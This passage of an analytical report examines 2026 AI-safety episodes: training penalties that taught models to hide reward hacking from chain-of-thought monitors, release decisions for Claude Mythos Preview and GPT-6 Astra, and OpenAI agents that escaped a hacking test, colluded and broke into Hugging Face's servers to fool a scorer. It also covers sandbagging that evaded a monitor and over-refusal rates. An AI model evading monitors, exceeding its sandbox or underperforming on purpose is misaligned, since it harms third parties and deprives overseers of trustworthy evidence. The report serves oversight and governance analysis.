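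The 61% figure probably reflects the model writing less about shortcuts even when it still mentioned them. Given the gap between 61% and 10%, it cannot be the fall in openly admitted shortcuts, because the total number of shortcuts would then have had to drop by almost half, which is inconsistent with the other figures.

In a comparable Google run, the grader could no longer see the reasoning. Talk of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the fall in such talk. The run is not evidence that the penalty caused the 26% rise, because a model can find more shortcuts as training continues, regardless of what the grader sees. The size of the effect in one small run is also a poor guide to what would happen in a large one.

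### Why the penalty worked against its purpose

A model penalized for writing about a shortcut can avoid the penalty by no longer taking the shortcut or by no longer mentioning it. If the shortcut still earns a reward, the model scores higher by taking it without mentioning it.

*Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) analyses this incentive for an agent that receives a reward for completing its task and a penalty when an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a rule. In the simplest case, breaking the rule increases the agent's expected total whenever the extra reward is greater than the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection. Suppose a shortcut is worth one extra point and the penalty is 1.25 points. At the start of Google's run, someone reading the reasoning could have caught at most 88.8% of the shortcuts. At that rate the average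 penalty would have been 1.11 points, more than the shortcut was worth. By the end, the penalty in Google's run had lowered the maximum detection rate to 63.6%, which would have reduced the average penalty to 0.80 points, less than the shortcut was worth.

Baum concludes that a better monitor helps but does not remove the incentive, and that further training can make an agent better at evading the monitor. The argument is theoretical, and how far it applies to a particular model depends on how easily that model can separate what it writes from what it does.

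Risk managers use the model's written reasoning to estimate residual risk, and an auditor or regulator may later rely on that estimate. But if a safety team's managers judge it by how often the model talks about cheating, the penalty looks like a success. A company could promise in its safety framework to monitor reasoning, keep that promise, and pass a compliance audit even though the penalty had made the monitoring much less informative.

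Engineers can avoid most of this by using the reasoning to find faults in the graders and fixing those, rather than penalizing the reasoning. In the example of the faulty program, if they read that the model plans to copy in five answers, they could add tests it has not seen. The shortcut would stop earning a reward, and the model would have no reason to conceal anything. This is slower than a general penalty because engineers have to repair each grader separately.

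### Whether the reasoning was good evidence to begin with

A serious objection to all of this is that written reasoning may not reflect the computation that produced the answer. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, distinguish three ways this can happen. A model may settle on an answer first and then write a plausible justification. It may need to write at length to compute the answer, even though the words do not describe what it computes. Or the words may carry information that an ordinary reader cannot see. Different tests detect each problem, and none detects all three. Google's figures partly support the objection, since 11.2% of the shortcuts went unmentioned even at the start.

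The usual reply is that evidence can be useful without being complete. METR (2025), citing Google DeepMind's research, reports that reasoning tends to be more faithful when a model needs it to finish the task. The most dangerous tasks are likely to be hard ones. If a model's reasoning admits to a shortcut, that is strong evidence that the model took one, but the lack of an admission is only weak evidence that it didn't. A company that accounts for this difference can still catch many problems.

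The reply seems right, but only if the company knows roughly how much it is missing. At the start of the invented example, a reviewer who finds 89 admitted shortcuts and knows that about 11% go unmentioned can correctly estimate a total of 100. By the end, a larger share goes unmentioned. A reviewer who doesn't notice the change and applies the same correction to 80 admissions will estimate a total of 90, when the real number is 126.

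Google could notice the problem because it also had the finished solutions as evidence. On many tasks, a shortcut leaves no obvious trace in the finished work, and developers need the written reasoning most on those tasks.

Newer models may weaken the reply. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* presented the finding in its title as reassuring. By September, according to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI was reporting that GPT-6 Astra had substantially more control over its reasoning than earlier models. A model probably needs this control to mislead anyone deliberately through its reasoning, but having it does not mean the model uses it that way.

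Google assessed Gemini 4 Argon's control as no higher than that of its predecessor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, after allowing for the length of the reasoning. This comparison offers little reassurance if the earlier model was already a problem. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro has more of this ability than any current model, and that nobody knew this when it was released because the test did not yet exist. Google describes Argon's reasoning as "legible, informative, and free of spontaneous obfuscation", but concedes that it is harder to monitor than that of past models.

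Some researchers hope to train models to write more informative reasoning. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports gains from this, both in models whose reasoning had degraded and in models whose reasoning had not. It is not yet known how long the gains last under further training. The simplest rule a company could adopt is never to let training scores depend on the reasoning, but this method may require them to.

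### The same error at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI made a mistake similar to Google's. *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* discloses that the company accidentally graded reasoning while training several models it later released, including GPT-5.4 Thinking, despite having a policy against doing so. A new automated system detected the error after the models were released. OpenAI's analysis found no clear loss of monitorability, meaning how well a reader of the reasoning can detect misbehaviour, but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

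The nonprofit Redwood Research examined that analysis in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. Its reviewer judged that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern from the incident, which suggests that some accidents of this kind do less damage than Google's.

Anthropic's record is worse in one respect, because it made the error more than once. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that about 8% of the chains of thought in Claude Mythos's training were exposed to the reward function. The same fault affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 and went unnoticed for a long time. Anthropic had already found a smaller exposure in Opus 4.6, and Redwood Research fairly argues that Anthropic should have reworked its development process then. A policy against grading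 the reasoning does little good if nobody checks what the grader receives, and OpenAI's automated system shows that software can do at least part of the checking.

### Who makes the choice and who has to record it

The researchers and engineers who build a training run, the first line in the three lines model, normally decide what its grader sees, and they may consider this a minor setting. Google DeepMind has senior bodies for larger questions, including an AGI Safety Council led by its co-founder Shane Legg. According to Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety*, the council works to protect the company's processes, systems and research against extreme risks. Such a council can set a rule about written reasoning, but it is unlikely to review the settings of each small experiment.

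Google penalised the reasoning by accident. Its own staff measured the effect by analysing an existing run, and presumably only the people running it could have stopped it. Dragan and Popa present the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning, which is a current rule that Google can change.

The rule does not address every possible cause of lost monitorability. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists several others, including that the same model writes both the reasoning and the graded answer, so pressure on the answer may spill over into the reasoning. The steady wording in Google's comparison run suggests that any such spillover was small there.

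External duties to record such a choice are weak. Davies and Bearman describe disclosures about monitorability as voluntary. Annex XI of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document their training methods and what they designed a model to optimise for. That could cover an intentional penalty, but a developer cannot document an accident it has not discovered. An experimental run that never leads to a product may also fall outside the duty. Anthropic's plan to log all critical development work, described earlier, might capture such a change, but it is not a legal requirement.

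Davies and Bearman want developers to report five indicators, including how faithful the reasoning is and how much it helps a monitor. They mostly chose measures of the damage and left out its causes. Outsiders often cannot verify whether a company put training pressure on the reasoning, and companies consider training details commercially sensitive. Davies and Bearman also recommend measuring faithfulness before and after the later stages of training, which would partly make up for this, because a reviewer who saw a sharp fall would know to ask what had changed. Dragan and her colleague Rohin Shah go further, calling for more scrutiny of the training practices themselves.

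Companies that report a loss of monitorability are not obliged to fix it. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" in GPT-6 Astra and released the model anyway.

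## Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's Astra models: how companies decide on release

GPT-6 Astra was also the first model that OpenAI rated "Critical" for cyber risk, the top level in its safety framework. OpenAI had to decide whether to release it anyway, and Anthropic had faced a similar decision in April with Claude Mythos Preview. The two companies made several different release decisions within a year.

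| 2026 | Model | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic gives it to selected organisations only |
| 9 June | Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic releases it generally, with added safeguards |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI releases it in phases, starting with businesses |
| September | GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI cancels it |
| By December | GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI has released it, also with a Critical rating |

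### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations, including Apple (MacRumors, 2026), through Project Glasswing so that they could secure their own software. It matters who gets the model first because a model that can find a weakness can help the software's owner repair it or help a criminal exploit it.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research organisation, tested Mythos Preview on a simulated corporate network that takes 32 steps to compromise. The model completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, which no model had done before. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. The institute's simulated networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alert, so these results are weak evidence of how the model would perform against a well-defended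 company.

In June the research group Epoch AI published *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, a review of the public evidence. The review found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but the practical gain in discovering flaws was unclear.

Epoch AI's review supports the restriction better than it supports Project Glasswing. Attackers do damage by exploiting flaws, so a large improvement in a model's ability to exploit them is a good reason to keep it from the public. Defenders mainly need to find flaws, although a working exploit helps them decide which ones to repair first. If Mythos Preview was not much better at finding flaws, the partners gained less from having it early. Repairs may be the bottleneck anyway. MacRumors reports that Apple limited submissions to its bug bounty programme because it was struggling with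 the volume.

The head start was also short. Within weeks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 roughly matched Mythos Preview in the AI Security Institute's tests, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The institute also found that recent open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's filters, performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. It cautioned that open models might not repeat the jump Mythos Preview made. Anthropic put a model of the same class on general sale after about two months.

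Anthropic seems to have restricted Mythos Preview on its own judgement, not because its Responsible Scaling Policy required it, since even the August Risk Report left cyberattacks out of the core risks. Acting without a threshold let the company respond quickly to a danger its policy had not covered. But it also left outsiders with no written condition for ending the restriction, so they could not check whether Anthropic had met one by June.

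### Claude Fable 5 and the cost of a filter

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. This requires a filter to identify dangerous requests, and every filter misclassifies some.

In an invented example, users send one million requests, 100 of which are harmful. The filter catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.5% of the legitimate ones, so it stops 95 harmful requests and about 5,000 legitimate ones. It classifies about 99.5% of all requests correctly, but because harmful requests are so rare, fewer than 2% of the requests it stops are harmful.

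Engineers can make the filter looser or stricter, with results like these:

| Setting | Harmful requests stopped, out of 100 | Legitimate requests stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Loose (catches 85%, wrongly flags 0.1%) | 85 | About 1,000 |
| Middle (catches 95%, wrongly flags 0.5%) | 95 | About 5,000 |
| Strict (catches 99%, wrongly flags 2%) | 99 | About 20,000 |

Moving the filter from the loose to the middle setting stops ten more harmful requests but also blocks 4,000 more legitimate ones, or 400 for each harmful request stopped. Moving from middle to strict stops only four more harmful requests and blocks another 15,000 legitimate ones, or 3,750 for each one stopped. If each wrongly blocked request loses the company one dollar of business, the strict setting costs an extra $15,000 per million requests. That is too much to pay if the four harmful requests were for help defacing websites, but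 well worth paying if any of them would have shut down a hospital. Engineers can measure how many requests the filter stops, but someone still has to judge how much harm the missed ones could do.

The company loses revenue when it frustrates customers, but strangers suffer most of the harm from harmful requests it fails to block. A company that considered only its own income would therefore set its safeguards too loosely. This is the usual economic case for regulation, and it applies even when everyone at the company means well.

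The average also doesn't show whose requests are blocked. Suppose 10,000 of the million requests come from security professionals, whose work looks much like an attacker's. If all the false alarms fall on them, the middle setting blocks half of their requests. Few other users would notice the filter, but the model would be much less useful to the people best placed to fix the vulnerabilities attackers would exploit.

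Sending flagged requests to a weaker model, as Anthropic did, makes false alarms less disruptive. The 5,000 legitimate users get a poorer answer instead of none, so the company can use a stricter filter. However, this only works while the weaker model is safe enough to answer the harmful requests that reach it, and that model was often the company's strongest a few months earlier.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests by the nonprofit SecureBio that show a similar trade-off. SecureBio gave the models benign biology requests and others it thought they should refuse. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests SecureBio thought it should, up from 66.2% for OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, roughly halving the share that got through. But it also refused 4.7% of the benign requests, up from 1%. Ordinary users would presumably see far fewer refusals, since most never ask about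 biology.

### High and Critical in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers risks of severe harm in three categories: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Each category has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model at High significantly increases existing risks of severe harm, while one at Critical could cause such harm in a way that has no ready precedent.

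For cybersecurity, a model needs to meet either half of a definition:

- *High.* The model automates whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets, or automates the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice.
- *Critical.* Without human help, the model finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems. Or it plans and carries out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

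OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a High model, and must secure the model during development. A Critical model needs safeguards against severe harm during development as well, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. One reason is that a model capable of breaking into protected systems might also break out of the company's test environment.

The framework gives examples of safeguards for High models but none for Critical ones. Instead, OpenAI committed to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified a Critical standard, and it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. Postponing the question was reasonable in April 2025, when nobody could yet answer it well, but OpenAI would have to write the standard under pressure if a Critical model arrived sooner than expected.

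The company's Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, reviews the tests and safeguards and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a delegate appoints the group's members, makes the final decision and accepts any residual risk. They can also decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster". A board committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse a decision.

In the three lines model, the advisory group belongs to the second line. OpenAI's framework calls for outside security audits, but it does not assign an internal auditor to check whether the company followed the whole process.

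### The evidence for Astra's Critical rating

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" a Critical level in Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements and promised to let government agencies and selected safety organisations test the model. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the rating in *Path to Astra* (2026).

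The benchmark scores behind the rating are hard to interpret. Astra got 100% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code, but OpenAI suspected that the model had memorized some of them from its training data. On one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given but succeeded with a different one it had memorized. OpenAI's engineers then built a test from 20 flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended, and Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. During that test, it also found two previously unknown flaws.

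OpenAI's experts also ran long tests in which they supervised Astra but were not allowed to give it ideas. According to the system card, Astra produced a working attack on a widely used browser after 29 hours. The experts then realised that their copy of the browser lacked some of its normal protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official version, which took another 12 hours. A test on a well-protected operating system also succeeded within 12 hours. These results are better evidence than the benchmark scores because the flaws were new and were in software that people use.

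The security company Irregular found more limited capabilities. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it never succeeded against a fully hardened target. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a success rate on hard challenges of 39% for Astra, up from 17% for Sol. Neither model solved any challenges in the most difficult group.

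A company that wanted to avoid the Critical rating could have argued that the evidence fell short of the threshold. The threshold refers to "many" hardened systems, whereas OpenAI describes long tests on a browser and an operating system, and Irregular's fully hardened targets all withstood attack. OpenAI's critics should give it credit for assigning Astra the rating anyway, even though doing so delayed the release and required expensive safeguards.

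### How OpenAI reconciled the rating with release

OpenAI argues that a rating describes what a model can do, while the release decision depends on the residual risk. The company considered two ways Astra could cause severe harm. A malicious user could direct it to attack someone, or the model could take a harmful action nobody had authorised.

OpenAI trained Astra to resist jailbreaks by malicious users. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These tests covered only the model itself, while in ordinary use separate classifiers also check the conversation. Four private companies tested the combined safeguards and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI's own automated search did find new jailbreaks, which the company says it addressed.

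OpenAI also limited who could use Astra's most advanced abilities. Security professionals who pass its checks can apply for a programme called Daybreak Blue. In one set of tests, on tasks that involved showing that a flaw was exploitable, Astra completed 2.4% with ordinary access and 92% with Daybreak Blue. OpenAI can therefore keep a strict filter for the public and relax it for people it has checked, which addresses the problem of blocked security professionals in the filter example. The drawbacks are that OpenAI now decides who counts as a legitimate defender, and that an attacker who takes over a trusted account gets the same access.

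OpenAI tries to prevent unauthorised actions mainly by training Astra to stay within its instructions. It also added a monitor that reads Astra's reasoning and actions and can pause a task, but OpenAI admits that harm can occur before the monitor intervenes. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that a similar system inside the company adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it monitors.

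If OpenAI is right that these safeguards are strong enough, the release complied with the framework. The framework never prohibited releasing a model rated Critical, and anyone who thinks it should have disagrees with the rule. The framework also has an exception for unsafe competitors, similar to the one in Anthropic's old policy, but OpenAI does not rely on it in its published case for Astra.

OpenAI's promise to halt development until it had specified its safeguards is harder to reconcile with what happened. After the August warning, it stopped some of the work on Astra and continued the rest under stricter controls, while still deciding what those controls should be. On 18 August it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It released Astra 16 days later, using the Critical definition from 2025, and can fairly say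 that it had specified its safeguards before the release.

The order matters because a company that writes a standard for a model it is about to sell has an incentive to write one the model can meet. OpenAI may have resisted that incentive, but nobody outside the company can fully check whether the standard was strict enough. The public summary leaves out much of the internal safeguards report, partly to avoid helping attackers.

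Other results in the system card cast doubt on the ratings. OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide that it was doing so. A monitor reading Astra's reasoning detected fewer than 11% of the deliberate failures, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch this behaviour reliably if Astra did it unprompted.

A model cannot earn a Critical rating by underperforming, so the possibility that Astra deliberately underperformed casts no doubt on its cyber rating. It does weaken the reassuring results, such as OpenAI's rating of Astra below High for self-improvement, which is sound only if Astra was trying. There is no evidence that it wasn't, but a test that a model could secretly fail on purpose is a poor basis for deciding that the model needs fewer safeguards.

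### Conflicting tests of whether Astra stays within its limits

In July, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI then designed an experiment to see whether Astra would do something similar. It gave the model very hard hacking exercises and an opportunity to attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 56% of the tests that simulated the original conditions, and Astra never did. OpenAI called Astra its "most aligned model to date".

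On 28 September, 25 days after the release, the AI Security Institute published a contrary result. In its simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attack activity more often than previous OpenAI models, at a rate of 29.2% compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A supply-chain attack tampers with software or services that other organisations depend on.

Both results can be correct. OpenAI had worked specifically on Astra's respect for security restrictions, and it based its experiment on an incident it already knew about. Astra may have learned to behave well in similar situations without learning a rule that carries over to different ones. OpenAI came close to conceding this on 9 September, when it added to the system card that an absence of failures "does not establish reliability across settings". Neither the 56% nor the 29.2% is an estimate of how often a model misbehaves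 in ordinary use.

The timing is a problem for anyone relying on outside tests to inform a release. The institute examined Astra before launch, but it had limited time and could not complete its tests of how easily Astra could evade monitoring while working as an agent. By the time it published a result that conflicted with OpenAI's, businesses already had the model. A few more weeks of testing might have changed the release decision, or at least the safeguards.

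More testing also brings risks. During a routine cyber evaluation at the institute, AI agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The institute later investigated why one of the models, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had pursued a supply-chain attack. Independent testers therefore need the same kinds of isolation and monitoring as the companies whose models they test.

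### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra in the same month it released GPT-6 Astra. The decision shows that OpenAI can abandon a model, but outsiders can learn less from a cancellation than from a release. OpenAI's framework commits it to publish test results and its reasoning for major deployments. A model that never reaches customers may not count as a major deployment, so OpenAI may not have to publish a system card that outsiders could compare with its explanation.

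A company may cancel a model because it is dangerous, too unreliable to sell, too expensive to run, or about to be overtaken by its successor. Only the first reason would be good evidence that a safety framework had restrained the company, and the company's explanation will usually mix several. Regulators now mostly see the models that passed. If companies also published their main test results for cancelled models, regulators could see what standard a model actually has to meet for release.

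Cancelling a release also leaves some risk, because the weights still exist unless the company deletes them. Someone could steal them, and staff could keep using the model for research. A Critical model whose release was cancelled would still need the development safeguards that OpenAI's framework requires.

### The December network tests

On 1 December 2026 the AI Security Institute published tests of both Astra models on Zero Energy, a simulated corporate network and the hardest it had built. In the institute's earlier networks, its experts had arranged vulnerabilities into a path for the attacker. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that Zero Energy had no intentionally planted way in and that its design had gone through a security review, so the models had to find their own route.

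GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The fastest GPT-6.2 Astra run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports.

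The model succeeded in all 12 runs, a small sample but still an informative one. If the runs were independent and the model's true success rate on this network were below about 78%, it would have less than a 5% chance of succeeding 12 times in a row. The result is much weaker evidence about other networks, since the institute tested only one.

Three features of the test made the models' task easier than a real attack:

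- *The safeguards were off.* The institute disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the result does not show what someone could do with the public version. It does indicate what an attacker might gain by stealing the weights or getting past every safeguard.
- *Nobody was defending the network.* A company with a competent security team might notice an intruder within five hours and shut it out. How often it would do so is unknown, and the test gives no estimate.
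- *A setup error helped the models.* It gave them more initial access than the institute had intended. If the error affected all the runs equally, GPT-5.6 Sol had the same advantage and still failed. The error therefore weakens the claim that the network was hard more than it weakens the comparison between models.

Despite these limits, the institute thought the results supported OpenAI's Critical rating for both Astra models. They also partly settle the doubt left by Irregular's results, because Zero Energy was a hardened network and the models needed no human help. The results provide almost no evidence on whether OpenAI was right to release the models, because that depends on how well the safeguards work, and the institute had switched them off.

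A more useful test for the release decision would repeat the experiment with the safeguards on, active defenders, and attackers who have weeks to look for a jailbreak. The difference between the two success rates would directly measure how much risk the safeguards remove. It would also give risk managers a figure for residual risk from the same test as the figure for capability, which they rarely have.

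In *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, Constantin (2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now. This is sensible advice, but it also shows that after Astra's release every organisation with a network has to build and pay for better defences, while OpenAI collects the revenue.

### What governments could do about these releases

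The UK government measured what the models could do and warned potential victims. The AI Security Institute is a research body, so its findings did not bind Anthropic or OpenAI, and its tests depended on the access it had. In the United States, Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that the Pentagon affirmed its ban on Mythos on the day OpenAI released Astra. A ban on military use restricts one customer but does not protect the targets of criminals who use the model.

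At both companies, the chief executive had the main say over release. Some current proposals would require government approval first. In early September, an official with that power would have had OpenAI's favourable test of Astra's behaviour, but not the institute's contrary result, which came more than three weeks later.

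## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident: a safety test that harmed another company

Government approval of releases would not have prevented the Hugging Face incident, because OpenAI never intended to release the model mainly responsible for it. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off some of their safeguards to make the measurement accurate, and it ran them in a test environment without direct access to the internet. The models escaped that environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

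The incident involved two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research prototype that OpenAI used only internally. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each with its own hacking task. Two METR staff members and Redwood Research's chief scientist later investigated. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents contacted one another, although OpenAI meant to keep them isolated, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The prototype accounted for roughly 95% of the agents involved.

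According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and copied four private code repositories. Nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to attack anyone.

### What OpenAI knew, and when

| 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in training runs reach the internet without permission | One internal team notices |
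| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert | On-call staff trace it to a hacking test and advise that stopping is not required |
| 4–5 July | Agents' activity knocks out an internal service | Responders find that someone has taken administrator-level control of it |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests | Staff have repaired the weaknesses they know of |
| 11–13 July | The attack on Hugging Face peaks, and Hugging Face locks the remaining agents out | OpenAI is unaware of the attack |
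| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion | OpenAI asks the next day, as a customer, whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July | A security tool raises an alert about OpenAI's own systems | Staff trace it to the hacking test and start stopping the runs |
| 20–21 July | OpenAI tells Hugging Face, then the public | OpenAI has connected its agents to the intrusion |

The first alert that led OpenAI to the attack came on 19 July, three weeks after the earliest alert about the agents and eight days after they first extracted secrets from Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI found out only because the agents had also attacked OpenAI. Hugging Face might later have connected the attack to OpenAI without help, since its own investigation had found an OpenAI address.

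Even then, stopping the agents was slow. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began shutting down the runs at 17:37. In between, the agents read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down every workload using the prototype's model family, but on 29 July they had to shut down another version they had missed.

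Part of the attack ended before Hugging Face intervened. Many of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues think an unexpected outside process probably killed them. OpenAI did not yet know about the attack, so it cannot have been trying to end it.

### Why nobody stopped the test

The team that noticed unauthorised internet access in May had the earliest chance to raise the alarm. However, the leaders who handled the July outage still did not understand how significant the agents' behaviour was. OpenAI's technical report gives a partial explanation: such behaviour does "not always fit neatly" into the usual categories of safety or security incident. Security teams know how to respond to an intruder, and research teams know how to respond to a model that cheats on its task, but in this case the intruder was a model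 cheating on its task.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* treats the on-call staff's advice on 27 June as one of several missed warnings. The advice was defensible given what those responders had seen. The agents were hacking as part of a hacking test, and the activity behind the alert was inside OpenAI's research environment. The advice is much harder to defend given what OpenAI as a whole knew, because another team had already seen agents reach the internet.

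Wrongly continuing the test was also a far more expensive mistake than wrongly stopping it. Suppose, with invented figures, that stopping and repeating a test costs $100,000 and an escape would do $50 million of damage. Stopping is then worthwhile whenever the chance of an escape is above 0.2%. If the company expects to bear only $10 million of the damage, stopping is worthwhile for the company only when the chance is above 1%. Nobody on call can tell a 0.2% risk from a 1% risk, which is a good reason to set the rule in advance and make stopping the default.

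The outage of 4 July was the clearest warning. Responders took the damaged service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and reported a flaw to the company that makes the software. These repairs were sensible, but the responders treated the problem as a software weakness and did not address the agents' behaviour. Agents were on the internet again just after midnight UTC on 8 July, about three hours after the start of the first run that Wijk and colleagues examined.

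OpenAI set the limits for these tests, and its staff balanced security against usefulness based on their understanding of the threat at the time. OpenAI also measured the models' abilities, judged the alerts and approved the restart. No outsider checked the test while it ran. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI promises clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve a restart, which suggests that its staff were not clear enough about this in July.

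### Accurate tests and safe tests

If a model refuses to hack during a capability evaluation, it scores zero, and the company has measured only the model's refusals. A criminal who later found a jailbreak or stole the weights could use hacking abilities that nobody had measured. OpenAI had a good reason, then, to switch off the filters that block dangerous hacking requests. For the same reason, it gave some agents far more computing power for reasoning than any customer gets.

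Both choices made the measurement better and the test more dangerous. OpenAI's released products had much more protection than the July test:

| Protection | Released products | The July test |
|---|---|---|
| Filters for dangerous hacking requests | On | Off |
| Instructions to stay within limits | Detailed in the coding tool Codex | Lighter and more generic |
| A second model that reviews risky actions | Available in Codex | Not applied |
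| Computing power for reasoning | Limited | Far higher for some agents |

The filters that block hacking were off during the test because they would have lowered the hacking score and made the measurement inaccurate. A monitor that reads the agents' reasoning and alerts a person would not have changed the score, and neither would a reliable way to shut the test down. OpenAI already had such monitors, but it had concentrated them on internal coding agents and major training runs, which it considered riskier, so nobody was reading the agents' reasoning during this test.

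The agents' reasoning would have been worth reading, because they often wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task or unethical. A few refused to take part, but more than 90% of those active at the height of the attack joined in anyway. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, although OpenAI improved the system after the incident and tested it on events it already knew about. Someone would also have had to be willing to act on the alert, and on 27 June the responders who received one let the test continue.

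OpenAI had a better result in a separate internal rollout, which it was monitoring. The commentator thezvi quotes the company's account, which describes the rollout as "limited and monitored". Staff spotted the model misbehaving, paused access, strengthened the safeguards and restored access under continued monitoring.

The instructions and surrounding software of OpenAI's products might also have helped. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that they could make models over 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure during the same hacking test. Even if that had cut the number of attacking agents from 700 to seven, the harm might not have fallen a hundredfold, because one agent's discovery drew in hundreds of others. A worst-case test also cannot always include these instructions, because a real attacker would remove them.

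It is harder to make a test both isolated and realistic. An agent with no outside connections is easy to contain, but it cannot install the software that realistic tasks require. Each connection OpenAI allowed for installing software was a possible way out.

The choice of tasks was easier to get right. The test, a benchmark called ExploitGym, has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. The benchmark's creators had warned that some tasks might be impossible. Leaving out the impossible ones would have made the test only slightly less accurate, although it is hard to tell them from tasks that are merely beyond today's models.

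The agents had worked out how to produce the answers without solving the tasks, but they believed that the automatic scorer would check their method. According to Wijk and colleagues, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. But OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check the method, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

Other developers have had similar accidents. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta both disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during pre-release tests. Anthropic found three escapes in a review of more than 141,000 runs of hacking tests. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), from the Chinese news site 千龙网, attributes them to badly configured network isolation at outside testers. That is about one escape in 47,000 runs, but a company that launches tens of thousands of agents at a time should expect to see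 events that rare. OpenAI reports that in the UK AI Security Institute's own incident, nobody had explicitly told the agents how they could and could not use the internet.

### OpenAI's four corrections

In its technical report, OpenAI set out changes in four areas.

1. *Security.* OpenAI is isolating risky workloads behind several independent barriers, so that one failure does not let a model out. It also uses its own models to attack the barriers and find weaknesses.
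2. *Monitoring.* Automated monitors must now watch all training and evaluation in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. If staff receive a top-level alert and cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the activity.
3. *Alignment.* OpenAI is training models to stop or ask for help when a task is broken or impossible, and to distrust instructions from agents that have no authority over them.
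4. *Incident response.* OpenAI is defining which behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who decides on pauses, containment, warnings to affected companies and restarts.

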